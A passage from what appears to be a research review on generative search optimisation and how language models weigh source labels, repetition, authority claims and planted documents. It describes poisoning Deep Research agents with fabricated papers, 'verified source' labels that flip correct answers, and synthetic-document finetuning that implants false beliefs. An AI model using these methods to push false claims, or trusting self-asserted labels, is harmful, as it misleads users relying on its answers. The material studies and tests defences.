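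The experiments described so far guaranteed the rewritten page a place in the context. *SAGEO Arena* removes this guarantee with a test environment of 171,003 web pages and 2,700 queries. Search software retrieves passages, a second model reranks them, and GPT-5-mini writes an answer from the top ten. For each query, the researchers chose a page at random from the top ten, rewrote it without knowing the query, put it back in the collection and reran the whole search.

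On average, ten kinds of rewriting of the body text made pages do worse at every stage. The share of pages retrieved in the top 20 fell from 58% to 53%. After reranking, only 84% of the pages were still in the top ten, and the share cited in the answer fell from 50% to 47%. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the answers, the share cited fell from 77% to 68%.

One reason is that the retrieval software scored passages by the words they shared with the query, and one rewrite had changed "eating" to "alimentary routines". When the researchers switched to software that compares meanings, the number of pages in the top 20 fell by 2% instead of 9%. Commercial engines that match meaning may therefore demote pages with unusual wording less than the main result suggests.

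The design also made a fall at the reranking stage more likely. Every page started in the top ten, so no page could move into it, and some were probably there because their exact wording suited the query. Including pages that started just outside the top ten would show how many of them a rewrite could move into it.

The largest losses came from AutoGEO, a system that learns rules from the pages that engines prefer and rewrites other pages to follow them. *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively* (2025) tested it with small models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Martinez reports an average improvement of 36% when the engine has already retrieved the page. In *SAGEO Arena*, AutoGEO cut citations by 22%.

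These results are compatible. An answer can cite only the pages in the model's context, so dividing the citation rate by the proportion of pages still in the top ten gives the rate among the pages that survived:

| Version of the page | Still in the top ten | Cited, if still there | Cited overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Body rewritten, average of ten methods | 84% | 56% | 47% |
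| Body with added statistics | 90% | 53% | 48% |
| Body rewritten by AutoGEO | 58% | 67% | 39% |
| Only titles, descriptions, headings and markup rewritten, average | 83% | 63% | 52% |

Pages rewritten by AutoGEO were about a third more likely to be cited if they still reached the model, which is close to the improvement with fixed sets of pages. They did worse overall because 42% of them never reached the model.

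The pages that dropped out were probably weaker, so we can't conclude from the middle column that the rewriting helped. In the extreme case where the model would have cited none of them, the surviving AutoGEO pages would have had a citation rate of 86% without any rewriting. Fixed sets avoid this problem, so the two designs complement each other.

Rewriting only the titles, descriptions, headings and markup raised the proportion of pages in the top 20 at retrieval by 22%. These changes helped pages reach the model, but the answers drew most of their quotations from the body text. The size of the increase depends on the researchers' decision to give each of these fields as much weight in the search as a passage of body text. Rewriting them would help less in a search engine that gave them less weight.

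The researchers used these findings to design a method for the whole chain. It puts the main names and figures in the title and description, starts the body with the main claim, and replaces vague pronouns with the name of the subject. The citation rate rose from 50% to 58%, the best result in the study. But the researchers developed and tested the method in the same environment, so it still needs testing elsewhere.

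Newer work often returns to fixed sets. In *Query Implied Generative Engine Optimization*, Ramakrishna and Andreopoulos (2026) look for related topics that a page leaves out and add a clause or sentence about them. This increased the page's share of the answer by up to 15.9%, and pages gained nearly twice as many citations as they lost. The additions could also help retrieval, since a page that covers more topics may match more queries, but an experiment with a fixed set can't show that.

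### How strong is the evidence?

Martinez grades the field's main claims as of July 2026. The following concern rewriting:

| Confidence | Claim |
|---|---|
| High | Changing a page already in the context can change how the answer ranks, cites or uses it |
| High | Relevance to the question and position in the context matter a great deal |
| Moderate | Facts that are easy to extract, and a suitable structure, often help |
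| Moderate | Methods that learn from results often beat fixed recipes |
| Moderate | Gains can shrink as competitors adopt the same method |
| Low | Honest rewriting lastingly helps several engines find a page |
| Very low | Citation scores predict clicks, sales or revenue |
| Rejected | "GEO increases visibility by 40%" |

The grades fit the experiments well. The "high" grade for the first claim means only that a change to the page can have an effect, so it is consistent with *C-SEO Bench*, which shows how often a particular change has no effect.

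Martinez also ranks study designs from A to E. Randomised trials that measure visits or sales get an A, repeated tests of live engines a B, and tests that hand files to a commercial system a C. A complete experimental search system such as *SAGEO Arena* gets a D, and a fixed set of pages an E. This order suits a business deciding whether to pay for GEO, but it is less suited to studying how a model weighs a text it is reading, because a fixed set of pages controls everything else that could affect the answer.

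The newest models in these experiments include GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Because the effects varied widely between models, the exact figures may not apply to assistants in use at the end of 2026. The effects of relevance and position are the most likely to carry over, since they appeared across many models and several experimental designs.

### What a rewrite buys

The filter's manufacturer can reasonably expect a modest gain from clear writing. She should use her customers' words, put her answer first, and state the K2's test result in a passage that makes sense on its own. These changes also help human readers. Replacing ordinary words with technical ones or adding text that makes the answer harder to find is risky. If her competitors make the same improvements, she may gain no advantage over them, though customers will have better pages to read.

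A dishonest manufacturer can make all the same edits, and she can invent a laboratory result while her honest competitor has to pay for a test. If models favour any precise figure, the rewriting helps whoever spends less on finding out the truth. But the results for statistics are too mixed to say that inventing them reliably helps a page. Adding statistics raised a page's share in 2023 but delayed its citation in 2025.

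An engine can discourage some dishonest edits. Bagga and colleagues told their ranking models to list any products whose descriptions looked misleading or manipulative. This made obvious manipulation a disadvantage, and optimising the attacks tended to produce ordinary prose. They conclude that the remaining gains reflect real improvements in content. That goes too far if it means the descriptions became more accurate, because a plausible false figure in ordinary prose would not look misleading to the model.

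### Does the answer itself change?

Of these experiments, only Wan and colleagues' experiment measures whether rewriting a page changes the model's verdict on a factual question, and it used models from 2023. The product rankings are close to a verdict, because a shopper may treat the first recommendation as one. But there is no correct ranking to compare them with, so moving a listing from fifth to third could make the advice better or worse. Citation counts show even less about the verdict, since an answer can cite a page to disagree with it.

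A better experiment would use questions whose answers researchers know but the model hasn't learned, such as questions about unpublished laboratory tests. Researchers would write one page with the true result and another with a false one, rewrite both in the same way, and put each version among the same other pages. They would then ask the model the question in many wordings and record how often it repeated the page's claim.

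Suppose the model repeated 60% of the true claims and 30% of the false ones before the rewriting, and 70% and 40% afterwards. Those who wrote true claims and those who wrote false ones would each have gained ten percentage points. But a claim's appearance in the answer would now give users weaker evidence that it is true, with a likelihood ratio of 1.75 instead of 2.

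## Experiments that change the source label or the look of a document

A rewritten page may do better simply because it answers the question more clearly. Other experiments rule this out by keeping the claim the same and changing only the name attached to it or the format it appears in, such as a research paper or a forum post. These are the most direct tests of self-asserted metadata, because the researchers invent the labels and no evidence supports them.

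### Two tables from invented sources

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested which source a model follows when it has no other evidence to help it choose. They wrote tables describing 373 fictional people, buildings, products and other things. They then made copies that differed in one detail, such as a person's date of birth, and checked by hand that the alternatives were plausible. This gave them 7,440 pairs of conflicting tables. Because the subjects are fictional, a model can't have learned the right answer in training.

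Each table in a pair then got a fictional source: a government agency, a newspaper, a private individual, or a social media user with a name like @GrantedMortal7505. Thirteen open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, had to choose between the two values, A and B. Schuster and colleagues measured how far the sources changed the probability of choosing A:

source preference = Pr(A | tables with sources) − Pr(A | tables without sources)

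Suppose a model gives A a probability of 50% when neither table has a source, and 70% when A comes from a civil registry and B from a social media user. Its preference for the registry is 20 percentage points. Subtracting the 50% removes any tendency to choose A for other reasons. The researchers also showed every pair in both orders to balance out any tendency to choose the first table.

All 13 models preferred a table with a named source to one marked "No source available", even when the source was an unknown social media user. Government agencies ranked highest, followed by newspapers, with private individuals and social media users last. Eleven of the 13 models ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. All of them also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers, while academic titles, age and gender had only weak effects. When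 the researchers added "Can't be answered" as an option, most models rarely chose it, and 11 of the 13 still produced the same ranking.

It is reasonable to trust a civil registry over an anonymous account for a date of birth. But no ranking of sources suits every subject, as Schuster and colleagues acknowledge. They cite a 1951 study in which Americans trusted the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more than the Soviet newspaper Pravda on atomic submarines. The preference for any named source is harder to defend. A name can help a reader trace a claim, but the names in these experiments could not be traced, and an author can invent a name in seconds.

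The researchers also asked the models directly which of two sources was more credible. The models usually expressed the same preference more strongly, but in 38 of 195 comparisons they expressed the opposite preference. Wan and colleagues had found a similar mismatch between the passages models rated as convincing and the passages they followed.

### Repetition

Schuster and colleagues then set one government table against a repeated claim from social media and measured how far this moved the models from their original preference.

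| Support for the social media claim | Average shift, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Two identical tables, each from a different user | 33.9 |
| One table that names both users | 6.2 |
| The same table twice, from the same user | 30.0 |

Both kinds of repeated table made all 13 models prefer the social media claim. When one table named both users, the models still preferred the government's claim.

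The models responded strongly to a second copy of the text and only slightly to a second source. A careful reader would do almost the opposite, because a second source may be an independent witness, unlike a second copy. Repeating a claim that had no source was usually enough to make the models prefer it to a claim that had one. The filter manufacturer might therefore gain more by publishing the same test result on several pages than by calling it "verified" on one, if the engine put all the copies in the context.

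Telling the models to assess each source's credibility and ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Schuster and colleagues therefore trained Gemma 3 4B, one of the smallest models, to resist repetition. An unchanged copy of the model (the teacher) read each conflict without repetition. The copy being trained (the student) read the same conflict with one table repeated and learned to match the teacher's probabilities. The student was also trained to match the teacher on conflicts without repetition, so that it would keep its original source preferences.

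Combining this training with a prompt about credibility cut the effect of repetition by 79.2%, from 45.9 points to 9.6, in conflicts between a government table and one with no source. The model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government. The training had used only newspapers and private individuals as sources, so its effect carried over to other kinds of source.

The researchers point out that removing duplicate tables before the model read them would also have worked. Duplicates are harder to remove on the web, where copies often differ in wording, and the researchers don't know whether their method would work there. The method also preserves the model's original source preferences, including bad ones.

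### "According to the verified source"

The facts in those tables were fictional, so neither answer was wrong. To measure the harm a label can do, Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, asked eight models trivia questions, then added a note that began "According to the verified source" and gave a wrong answer. Seven of the models switched to the wrong answer on between 45% (GPT-5.4) and 88% (Grok 4.20) of the questions they had previously got right. Gemini 3.1 Pro switched on only 0.6%.

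Every note gave the same wrong answer, but in all five open-weight models a hedged suggestion changed the fewest answers and "verified source" changed the most. The effect also depended on whether the claim came from a source or from the user. Grok's error rate rose by 80 percentage points when the verified source gave the wrong answer, but by less than one point when a user who claimed to be an expert gave it. GPT-5.4's rose by 35 points with the source and didn't rise at all with the user. Developers increasingly train models to avoid sycophancy, which means agreeing with users just to please them, but that training doesn't seem to have made these models equally cautious about sources.

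Kumar and Chopra also identified patterns in the models' internal activity that accompany each kind of endorsement. In three models, removing the pattern for sources reduced agreement with a wrong source by 64 to 78 points, while removing the pattern for users reduced it by at most 11. In a related experiment, removing a general pattern for authority cut Qwen3.5's rate of following wrong sources on trivia from 42.7% to 5.2%. They didn't test whether the model could still learn from a source that was right.

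In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, Ravikiran and Vohra (2026) compared different sources for the same wrong answer. They gave four models 5,000 multiple-choice questions in five languages and counted how often a model that had chosen the right option switched to the wrong one named in a note. Models switched in 41.1% of cases when the note read "A subject expert chose option X", and in 12.5% when it read "Most people who saw this question chose option X". The expert was the most persuasive source for every model.

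Other notes stated how often the source was correct:

| Model | Source correct 20% of the time | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.3% switched | 8.8% | 58.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 2.1% | 20.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.4% | 7.0% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 27.3% | 28.2% | 25.9% |

Qwen followed a source just as often when it was usually wrong as when it was usually right, so it can't have been using the number to decide which source to trust.

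Models are also influenced more by sources of higher rank. *Who Endorsed It?* (Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam, 2026) tested 11 models with between 4 and 32 billion parameters on questions in mathematics, law and medicine, and attributed suggested answers to people at four levels of expertise. On one set of medical questions, a small DeepSeek model answered 54.3% correctly without help. A board-certified physician's endorsement of the right answer raised this by 38.1 percentage points, and endorsement of a wrong answer lowered it by 35.6. A first-year student's endorsement of a wrong answer lowered it by only 1.9. The physician's wrong endorsements also made the model more confident, as we'd expect if it took them as strong evidence.

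These studies often changed the wording along with the source. Ni (2026), in *Position Matters More Than Channel*, separated the two effects, though only for Qwen3.5-27B. Ni used questions that the model almost never got wrong and added notes recommending a wrong option. Attributing a note to a professor or the session's organiser, instead of another participant, raised the error rate by about 10 points if the note only named an answer and about 25 if it also argued for it. The professor and the organiser had nearly the same effect. Writing "The answer is B" instead of "I think the answer is probably B, but I am not sure" added 16 points when the note only named an answer and 27 when it also argued for it. An author can adopt a confident tone as easily as claim a title, so models should give neither much weight.

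Attribution also has an effect outside tests with a fixed set of answers. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) gave seven models false statements in five languages and asked for study materials or academic papers on the subject. The models objected less often when the user said the statement came from a textbook than when it came from a friend. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) made a subtler change, from information that someone had "learned" to information that "someone said". With the second wording, models changed their probability estimates less, which is sensible because hearsay is weaker evidence. But they also moved their estimates in the wrong direction more often, which makes sense only if the speaker is likely to be wrong or dishonest.

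### Knowing which source is better

A record of past accuracy is better evidence than a title. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, tested whether models use such records. They wrote 500 scenarios in which observers disagree about a fact, such as where something is, and stated how often each observer's earlier reports had been correct. They asked 13 models which observer had the better record and, in a separate prompt, which report they would support. They then swapped the two records and asked again.

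The swap changes a model's choice by 100 percentage points if the model always supports the observer with the better record, and by zero if it ignores the records. In other scenarios, the researchers varied whether the reports rested on independent evidence.

| Model | Identified the better record | Effect of swapping records | Effect of independent evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 points | 1 point |
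| Kimi K2.6 | 100% | 88 points | 27 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73 points | 18 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 99% | 33 points | 55 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6 points | 70 points |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0 points | 0.4 points |

All six models could identify the more reliable observer, but they used this information differently. Qwen3.8-27B ignored it when choosing a report. GPT-5.4 relied mostly on whether the evidence was independent. GPT-6 Sol hardly responded to independence, possibly because it based its choice on the observers' records. Zhang and colleagues set no correct answer for these choices because the conflicts remain unresolved. But if the reports were otherwise equally good, a reader should prefer the observer who had been right more often.

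Instructions can close much of this gap. Zhang and colleagues organised the evidence and added an explicit rule for weighing it. The rule alone made two other Qwen models 39 and 47 points more responsive to the observers' records. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) reports a similar result for news articles shown with the outlet's name or logo. By default, the outlet outweighed the quality of an article's sourcing when the model judged credibility. Telling the model to ignore the outlet and weigh only the evidence cut the outlet's effect by 89%. In both studies, the models could weigh the better evidence but didn't by default.

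### A false paper in a research report

A Deep Research agent searches repeatedly, takes notes and writes a long report, which should give it many chances to catch a false claim. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Is Deep Research Reliable?* with MisKnow-Agent, a system that writes false documents. For each of 100 research tasks, MisKnow-Agent invented one false conclusion and wrote supporting documents attributed to institutions of high, medium and low authority. It presented each claim as a paper, news article, blog or forum post.

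One task was about simulating chemical catalysts in an electric field. The documents described a fictional new feature of Gaussian, a real chemistry program. They said the feature improved accuracy by at least 17.3% and that 92% of research groups in the field had adopted it.

The researchers tested two open-source systems, DeerFlow and WebThinker, each with three different models. They added the false documents to the results of live web searches and counted how many reports endorsed the false conclusion as their own. No report did so without a false document. One false document raised the average endorsement rate to 54.7%, and three raised it to 61.0%. Adding a fourth or fifth had no further effect.

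The next comparisons used up to three documents per task:

| Presentation or source | Reports that adopted the false conclusion |
|---|---|
| Paper, high authority | 61.0% |
| Blog, high authority | 53.0% |
| News article, high authority | 44.0% |
| Forum post, high authority | 37.5% |
| Paper, medium authority | 57.7% |
| Paper, low authority | 46.2% |

Presenting the claim as a paper rather than a forum post therefore made a bigger difference than attributing it to a prestigious institution rather than an obscure one. The authority comparison is cleaner, because the instructions required equally good writing at every authority level. The document styles differed in structure, voice and detail, so a paper also gave the agent more material to use. Authority had a much larger effect on Gemini Deep Research, a commercial system, which adopted the false conclusion in 54% of reports when the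 papers came from high-authority institutions and 8% when they came from low-authority ones.

The models could recognise these documents as false when asked to check them. Before the experiment, five models with search tools checked every document, and Zhu and colleagues kept only those that all five identified as false. Three of the five were the models that later ran DeerFlow and WebThinker. The perfect detection rate therefore results from this selection and doesn't show how well the models would detect misinformation in general. Agents writing a report, however, were looking for an answer and could copy one from a document into their notes without checking it.

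Zhu and colleagues tried two defences on DeerFlow. One added instructions to the user's question, telling the agent to treat information as unverified until a primary source or independent reliable sources supported it, and to qualify or omit any important claim without that support. In the other, a second agent searched for evidence on each important claim in the finished report, then corrected, qualified or removed the claims that didn't hold up.

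| Defence | Reports that adopted the false conclusion, across three models |
|---|---|
| None | 60–76% |
| Instructions before research | 37–57% |
| Checking the finished report | 20–58% |
| Both | 15–62% |

Using both worked best for two models. For the third, Intern-S1-Pro, adoption was 62% with both and 57% or 58% with only one. The checking agent searched the same mixture of real and false documents, so it could find another false one and treat it as confirmation. Such a check works only if it reaches evidence that the author of the false claim doesn't control.

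### Why some results seem to conflict

A document's position in the search results hardly mattered in MisKnow-Agent. Agents adopted the false conclusion in 66.2% of reports when the documents came first and 64.5% when they came last. In Ni's experiment, moving a note could change the error rate by more than 20 points. A note that gave only an answer did the most harm just before the model replied, where the error rate was 22%, compared with 11% when the note was in the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start). Adding a false argument reversed the pattern, with an error rate of 67% when the note came before the question and 40% when it came after the answer options.

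These experiments tested different kinds of position. Ni changed where a note appeared relative to a question that the model answered immediately. Zhu and colleagues moved documents within a list of search results, which the agents read and summarised before writing. Timing also had a large effect in their experiment. Agents adopted the false information in 40.5% of reports when the false documents arrived with the first search, and in 85.5% when they arrived just before the final writing. Agents that found them early had more time to find better evidence.

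Repetition also seems to matter in Schuster and colleagues' study but not in MisKnow-Agent. Schuster and colleagues made models choose between two rival claims, so a second copy of one could change the choice. The false conclusions in MisKnow-Agent often had no direct rival, since real websites have no reason to deny that an imaginary software feature exists. One document was often enough for a model to adopt the conclusion, so further copies had less room to increase adoption. Gemini was an exception. Its adoption rate doubled from 27% with one document to 54% with three.

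Studies also disagree about whether expertise matters. In *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026) varied eight features of how users present an opinion. According to Ni's summary of their results for 14 models, confident wording and an outside source had the largest effects, while claims of expertise or rank barely mattered. In most of the experiments where experts were persuasive, the expert was someone other than the user. Similarly, in Kumar and Chopra's comparison, several models that discounted a user's claim to be an expert deferred to a "verified source". An author who calls herself an expert on her own page is somewhere between these cases.

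The most puzzling conflict is within a single paper. Qi and Lerman (2026), in *Confident but Conflicted*, gave four models 12 health claims and then challenged their views. The challenge came from one of four sources, from an anonymous Reddit user to the World Health Organization (WHO), and cited evidence ranging from a small pilot study to a large randomised trial. They scored persuasion as

movement towards the challenge / (authority level × evidence level),

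where movement is measured on a seven-point scale and each level runs from 1 to 4. The main text reports "no consistent backfire", meaning that challenges didn't generally push models further into their original view. In the appendix, however, Qi and Lerman write that authority does backfire on claims stated in absolute terms.

The appendix appears to get the direction of the change wrong. The models had mostly agreed with the absolute claims, such as the claim that stretching before exercise has no benefit. When an authority persuaded them otherwise, their agreement fell, and the appendix treats this fall as backfire. The score above corrects for direction, and its average for these claims is positive in all four models, which means that the authorities persuaded the models on average.

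The score also makes the models look more resistant than they were. A two-point move after a pilot study from a Reddit user scores 2, while the same move after a large trial from the WHO scores only 0.125. Qi and Lerman write that the WHO label moved models one or two points on average towards clearly false claims, such as that vaccines cause autism, yet they report near-zero scores for these claims. Some resistance was real, since Qwen never changed its view on vaccines or 5G. Such resistance is sensible, because a WHO statement that vaccines cause autism is more likely to be fake than a real change of position.

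### When following a label is sound

In most of these experiments, the label was attached to a wrong answer. The model could not have determined this, because its input showed only that an expert disagreed with it. Whether it should have changed its answer depends on its confidence in that answer and how often such experts are right.

Suppose a model answering a ten-option question gives its own answer a probability of 55% and each other option 5%, and a source then chooses one of the other options. If the source is right 90% of the time and its errors are spread evenly over the wrong options, the probability of the source's option rises to 81%, and the model should switch. If the source is right only 20% of the time, its option rises to 11% and the model's own answer falls to 52%, so the model should keep its answer. In Ravikiran and Vohra's experiment, Gemma came closest to this pattern.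 GPT-5.4 hardly responded to the stated reliability, which is sensible if any author could have typed the number, but a mistake if it came from a real record.

The same experiment shows that deferring to experts can improve accuracy. The four models together answered 50% of questions correctly when the prompt contained an irrelevant sentence, 85% when the expert was right and 30% when the expert was wrong. Deferring this much would therefore help the models as long as the experts were right more than about 36% of the time, and real experts would easily exceed that rate on exam questions.

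The result is very different when a model already knows the answer. GPT-5.4 got about 8% of Kumar and Chopra's trivia questions wrong without a note and 49% wrong when a note from a "verified source" was wrong. Even if correct notes eliminated all its errors, the source would have to be right 84% of the time for the model to benefit from deferring this much. The phrase "verified source" alone doesn't justify that much trust, because the model can't tell from it who verified the source or how.

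Who wrote the label matters as much as its wording. Most of these experiments put the label in the prompt outside any web page, where a model might reasonably take it as information from the person or system asking the question. The same label on a shop's own website would be almost no evidence, because any shop can write one. If an engine passes the label on without indicating who wrote it, the model can't tell these cases apart.

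In most of these studies the models couldn't look anything up, so some of their deference was reasonable. That justification doesn't apply to the agents in MisKnow-Agent, which could search for the institution, the paper or the supposed software feature. The same models found the falsehoods when asked to check.

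## Experiments that put documents into training

A model can read a label in its context while it writes an answer, but it can't look back at a page it was trained on. It could still treat sources differently if it learned less from text that looked unreliable. Or it could absorb whatever the data repeat most, whoever wrote it. There is some evidence for both.

### Learning which tag to trust

The evidence for discounting comes from Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*. They trained Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, on facts about 4,000 famous people whose names they had replaced with meaningless aliases. The experiment went as follows:

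1. The model trained on definitions, each made of a tag, an alias and a name, such as "qwerty xyz Cleopatra". The tags were random strings, so the model had no reason to trust one more than another.
2. At the same time it trained on questions and answers about the aliases, such as what xyz did ("Queen"). Definitions with one tag always agreed with these answers. Definitions with another tag never did, so a definition might link abc to Socrates while the answers about abc fitted someone else.
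3. The model then trained on definitions of new aliases, some with each tag, but without any questions or answers.
4. The researchers asked it questions about the new aliases.

The model did better on new aliases whose definitions had the reliable tag. Nothing in step 3 favoured either tag, and the model learned to predict both kinds of definition equally well, so the difference must come from the first two steps. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call this implicit meta-learning, because the model had learned how much to learn from each source without being programmed to.

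The discount seems to happen while the model is learning, not when it answers. Simple classifiers trained on the model's internal activity could not recover which tag had introduced an alias, so the model probably wasn't remembering the tag and then deciding whether to trust it. Instead, the parameter changes that teach the model a reliable definition may also improve its answers about that alias. The researchers found that the changes that teach a definition were more like the changes that improve answers about its alias when the definition had the reliable tag.

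The effect was small, though it was consistent over 20 runs. It first became noticeable in models with a billion parameters, and it depended on the name coming last in the definition. The data were also artificial, as Krasheninnikov and colleagues acknowledge. Each tag was either always right or always wrong, unlike real sources, which are right about some things and wrong about others.

The researchers also tested tags that didn't perfectly indicate whether a definition was true. When a tag was unrelated to accuracy, the model ignored it, as it should. When the good tag was right for 95% of its aliases and the bad tag was wrong for 95%, the model absorbed false definitions with the good tag more than true definitions with the bad tag. So a liar who could use a trusted tag would benefit from it, even though other training text contradicted her.

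In the strangest result, the model did better on direct questions about who an alias referred to when the definitions had a third tag it had never seen than when they had the reliable tag. The researchers couldn't explain this, and the reliable tag did better when they ran both stages of training together. Even if the model had mainly learned to distrust the unreliable tag, that wouldn't explain why an unknown tag beat the reliable one. If the result carried over to real web pages, inventing a new label wouldn't put an author at a disadvantage.

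### What makes an implanted claim stick

Synthetic document finetuning trains a model further on generated documents that all assume some claim is true. Slocum and colleagues used it to implant claims such as the one about baking cakes at 450°F. They began with a several-paragraph description of a world in which the claim was true. A language model then generated a list of document types, wrote thousands of examples and revised them. For each claim, the researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 of these documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages.

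The work on tags prompted a test of whether credible-looking documents worked better. Claude rewrote the documents to cite well-known people and institutions, believable invented ones, or none. The choice of sources made no clear difference to how far the model adopted the claim. Replacing technical language with everyday words weakened belief on some tests, but those rewrites were also more generic, so the cause is uncertain.

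Agreement between the documents mattered much more. In another test, the researchers started with documents that contained inconsistencies, vague hints and leftover placeholders such as "[Name Here]". Removing the inconsistencies or stating the claim more directly substantially strengthened the model's belief in the claim, while making the documents more realistic did much less. When asked, Llama rated many of the final documents as obviously machine-written, but it still adopted their claims.

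Belief also depended on the number of documents. Slocum and colleagues tried 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each. Belief typically emerged between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, and by 10,000 it was high on simple questions about plausible claims. Obviously false claims, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law, needed more documents.

For plausible claims, training repeatedly on a smaller set of documents worked almost as well as training on a larger set. With the total held at 40,000 documents, paraphrases of a single description worked about as well as varied documents when the researchers asked about the claim directly, but varied documents worked much better when a task depended on the claim only indirectly. Copying a text can therefore teach a model to repeat a claim without teaching it to reason from it. Repetition within the context also matters.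 Schuster and colleagues found that repeating a claim from a less credible source there could reverse a model's source preferences.

### Documents marked as false

Slocum and colleagues tested whether a model that ignores signs of credibility would still respond to an outright warning. They put a disclaimer at the top of every document, stating that someone had inserted it into the training data to make models believe something false. A longer version also identified which parts were false. These warnings weakened belief in the obviously false claims but had little or no effect on the plausible ones. Calling each text a "fake document from Makebelievistan" didn't help either.

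The model could understand the warnings. When the researchers showed it a document and asked whether the document was trustworthy, the model easily found the disclaimer and recognised the document as false. Either it didn't use this ability in training, or using it didn't stop it from learning the claim as true.

A label did work when the researchers trained the model on conversations instead of documents and began each one with an instruction that listed the false facts and told the model to pretend they were true. Once they removed the instruction, the model no longer held the false beliefs. They suspect the training changed how the model plays a role but not its ordinary answers. The same instruction at the top of a document weakened belief but did not reliably prevent it.

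Models may also miss a negation inside the sentence. In a side experiment, Krasheninnikov and colleagues replaced their random tags with "is" and "is not". The model was better at giving the name that went with an alias after training on statements of the form "xyz is Cleopatra" than after "xyz is not Cleopatra". But it was no better at answering questions about the person's life, such as which country she lived in. The model seems to have associated xyz with Cleopatra in both cases. This was one small model from 2023, so newer ones may handle negation better.

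These results raise a concern for anyone who writes about false claims to correct them. But an ordinary fact check argues against the claim throughout, while Slocum's documents opened with a warning and then assumed the claim was true. Stating the correct version seems safer than repeating the false one under a warning.

### Why a tag can matter when a warning doesn't

In training, a text is useful to the model if it helps predict other text, which can explain much of the disagreement. In the experiment with tags, a model that treated the bad tag as reliable would have made worse predictions about a thousand aliases, so training favored discounting that tag. In the experiment with disclaimers, nothing contradicted the claim. The rest of each document after the warning was still written as if cakes bake at 450°F, and a model that had absorbed this could predict that text more easily.

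*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) offers a similar explanation of implicit meta-learning, in which the model infers how reliable a source is from whether the rest of the training data supports what the source stated. On this view, a label affects learning only if it has a track record, which Slocum and colleagues' newly written disclaimer did not have.

This doesn't fully explain why famous institutions made no difference. Llama had already trained on a huge amount of web text, in which well-known universities were presumably right more often than unknown ones. Perhaps their record was too mixed for the model to learn from. The effect of credibility may also have been too small to see, because the researchers tested it on their final set of documents, which already implanted most claims. Repeating the test with about 2,000 documents, where belief is only starting to emerge, would make any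 effect easier to detect.

Developers can deliberately build training data in which the statements under a label are treated as true. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) wanted a model to believe any statement placed in a "facts" tag, because this would help researchers test how models behave in invented situations. They wrote about 10,000 false facts and, for each one, generated 200 to 500 documents that assumed it was true. During training, the fact always appeared in the tag before the document.

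The researchers then put facts the model had never seen in the tag. The original Qwen3-8B acted on such a fact without attributing it to the prompt in 9% of answers to simple questions. This rose to 65% after training with 100 facts and 86% after training with 10,000. When a user pushed back, the new beliefs were weaker than ordinary implanted beliefs. Still, the model had learned a general rule that text after the tag would agree with the tag's contents.

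An author's "verified" label has no such guarantee. At most, a model could learn from other text how often pages with that label are right.

### Addresses added by the trainer

A model's developer can also add information about sources that no author controls. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method called MeCo, which puts each page's domain name, such as en.wikipedia.org, before its text. The model is trained to predict the text but not the domain name. MeCo includes the names for the first 90% of training and leaves them out for the last 10%, so that the model also works without them.

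A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way on 160 billion tokens scored 56.7% on average over ten tests of knowledge and reasoning. Ordinary training needed 240 billion tokens to reach the same score, so the addresses cut the data needed by a third. Replacing each address with a random string worked just as well, so the benefit in training came from showing the model which pages belonged together rather than from trustworthy-sounding names.

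Follow-up studies disagree about which other metadata help. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi, 2025) compared full web addresses with scores for educational quality and with labels for topic and format, and found that only the addresses helped. A model trained with them needed 60 billion tokens to match ordinary training on 100 billion, but the advantage appeared only when the test prompt included five worked examples. Without examples, the scores were 46.9% and 46.7%. Fan et al. also tried MeCo's procedure and found no improvement, possibly because they used different data and tests.

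The quality scores in that study were whole numbers, and the dataset contained only three levels. Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond URLs*, tried again with more precise scores and got a speed-up comparable to that from addresses. The table shows how much each addition improved the average test score in the two studies that tried the widest range:

| Text added before each page | Study | Gain in percentage points |
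|---|---|---|
| Domain name | Gao | 1.0 |
| Domain name as a random string | Gao | 1.0 |
| Two- or three-word topic written by a model | Gao | 0.9 |
| Only the ending, such as "org" | Gao | 0.5 |
| Full address | *Beyond URLs* | 1.0 |
| Precise quality score | *Beyond URLs* | 0.6 |
| Rounded quality score | *Beyond URLs* | −0.1 |
| Five new tokens with no content | *Beyond URLs* | 0.4 |

Detail seems to matter more than quality itself. In the last row, tokens that carried no information about the page produced almost half the gain from full addresses, which is a reason not to read too much into these gains. Adding an address and a precise score together gave no lasting benefit over ordinary training.

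These studies measured the model's general ability, and none tested whether it became less likely to believe false claims from poor websites. Gao and colleagues suggest that the model may learn to prioritise useful sources, or that it may better organise what it learns without learning which sources are good.

Even so, a web address differs from an author's own label because the trainer adds it to every page by the same rule. It also connects a page to everything else on the site, whereas a label like "expert-reviewed" connects it only to other pages that use the same phrase. If a model did learn to discount some sites, the filter's manufacturer could escape a bad record only by moving to a new domain, where she would have no record at all.

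A quality score also comes from someone other than the author, but it is easier to game. The software that calculated these scores had learned from a language model's ratings of how educational pages were. It used only the text of each page, so a well-written false page could score highly.

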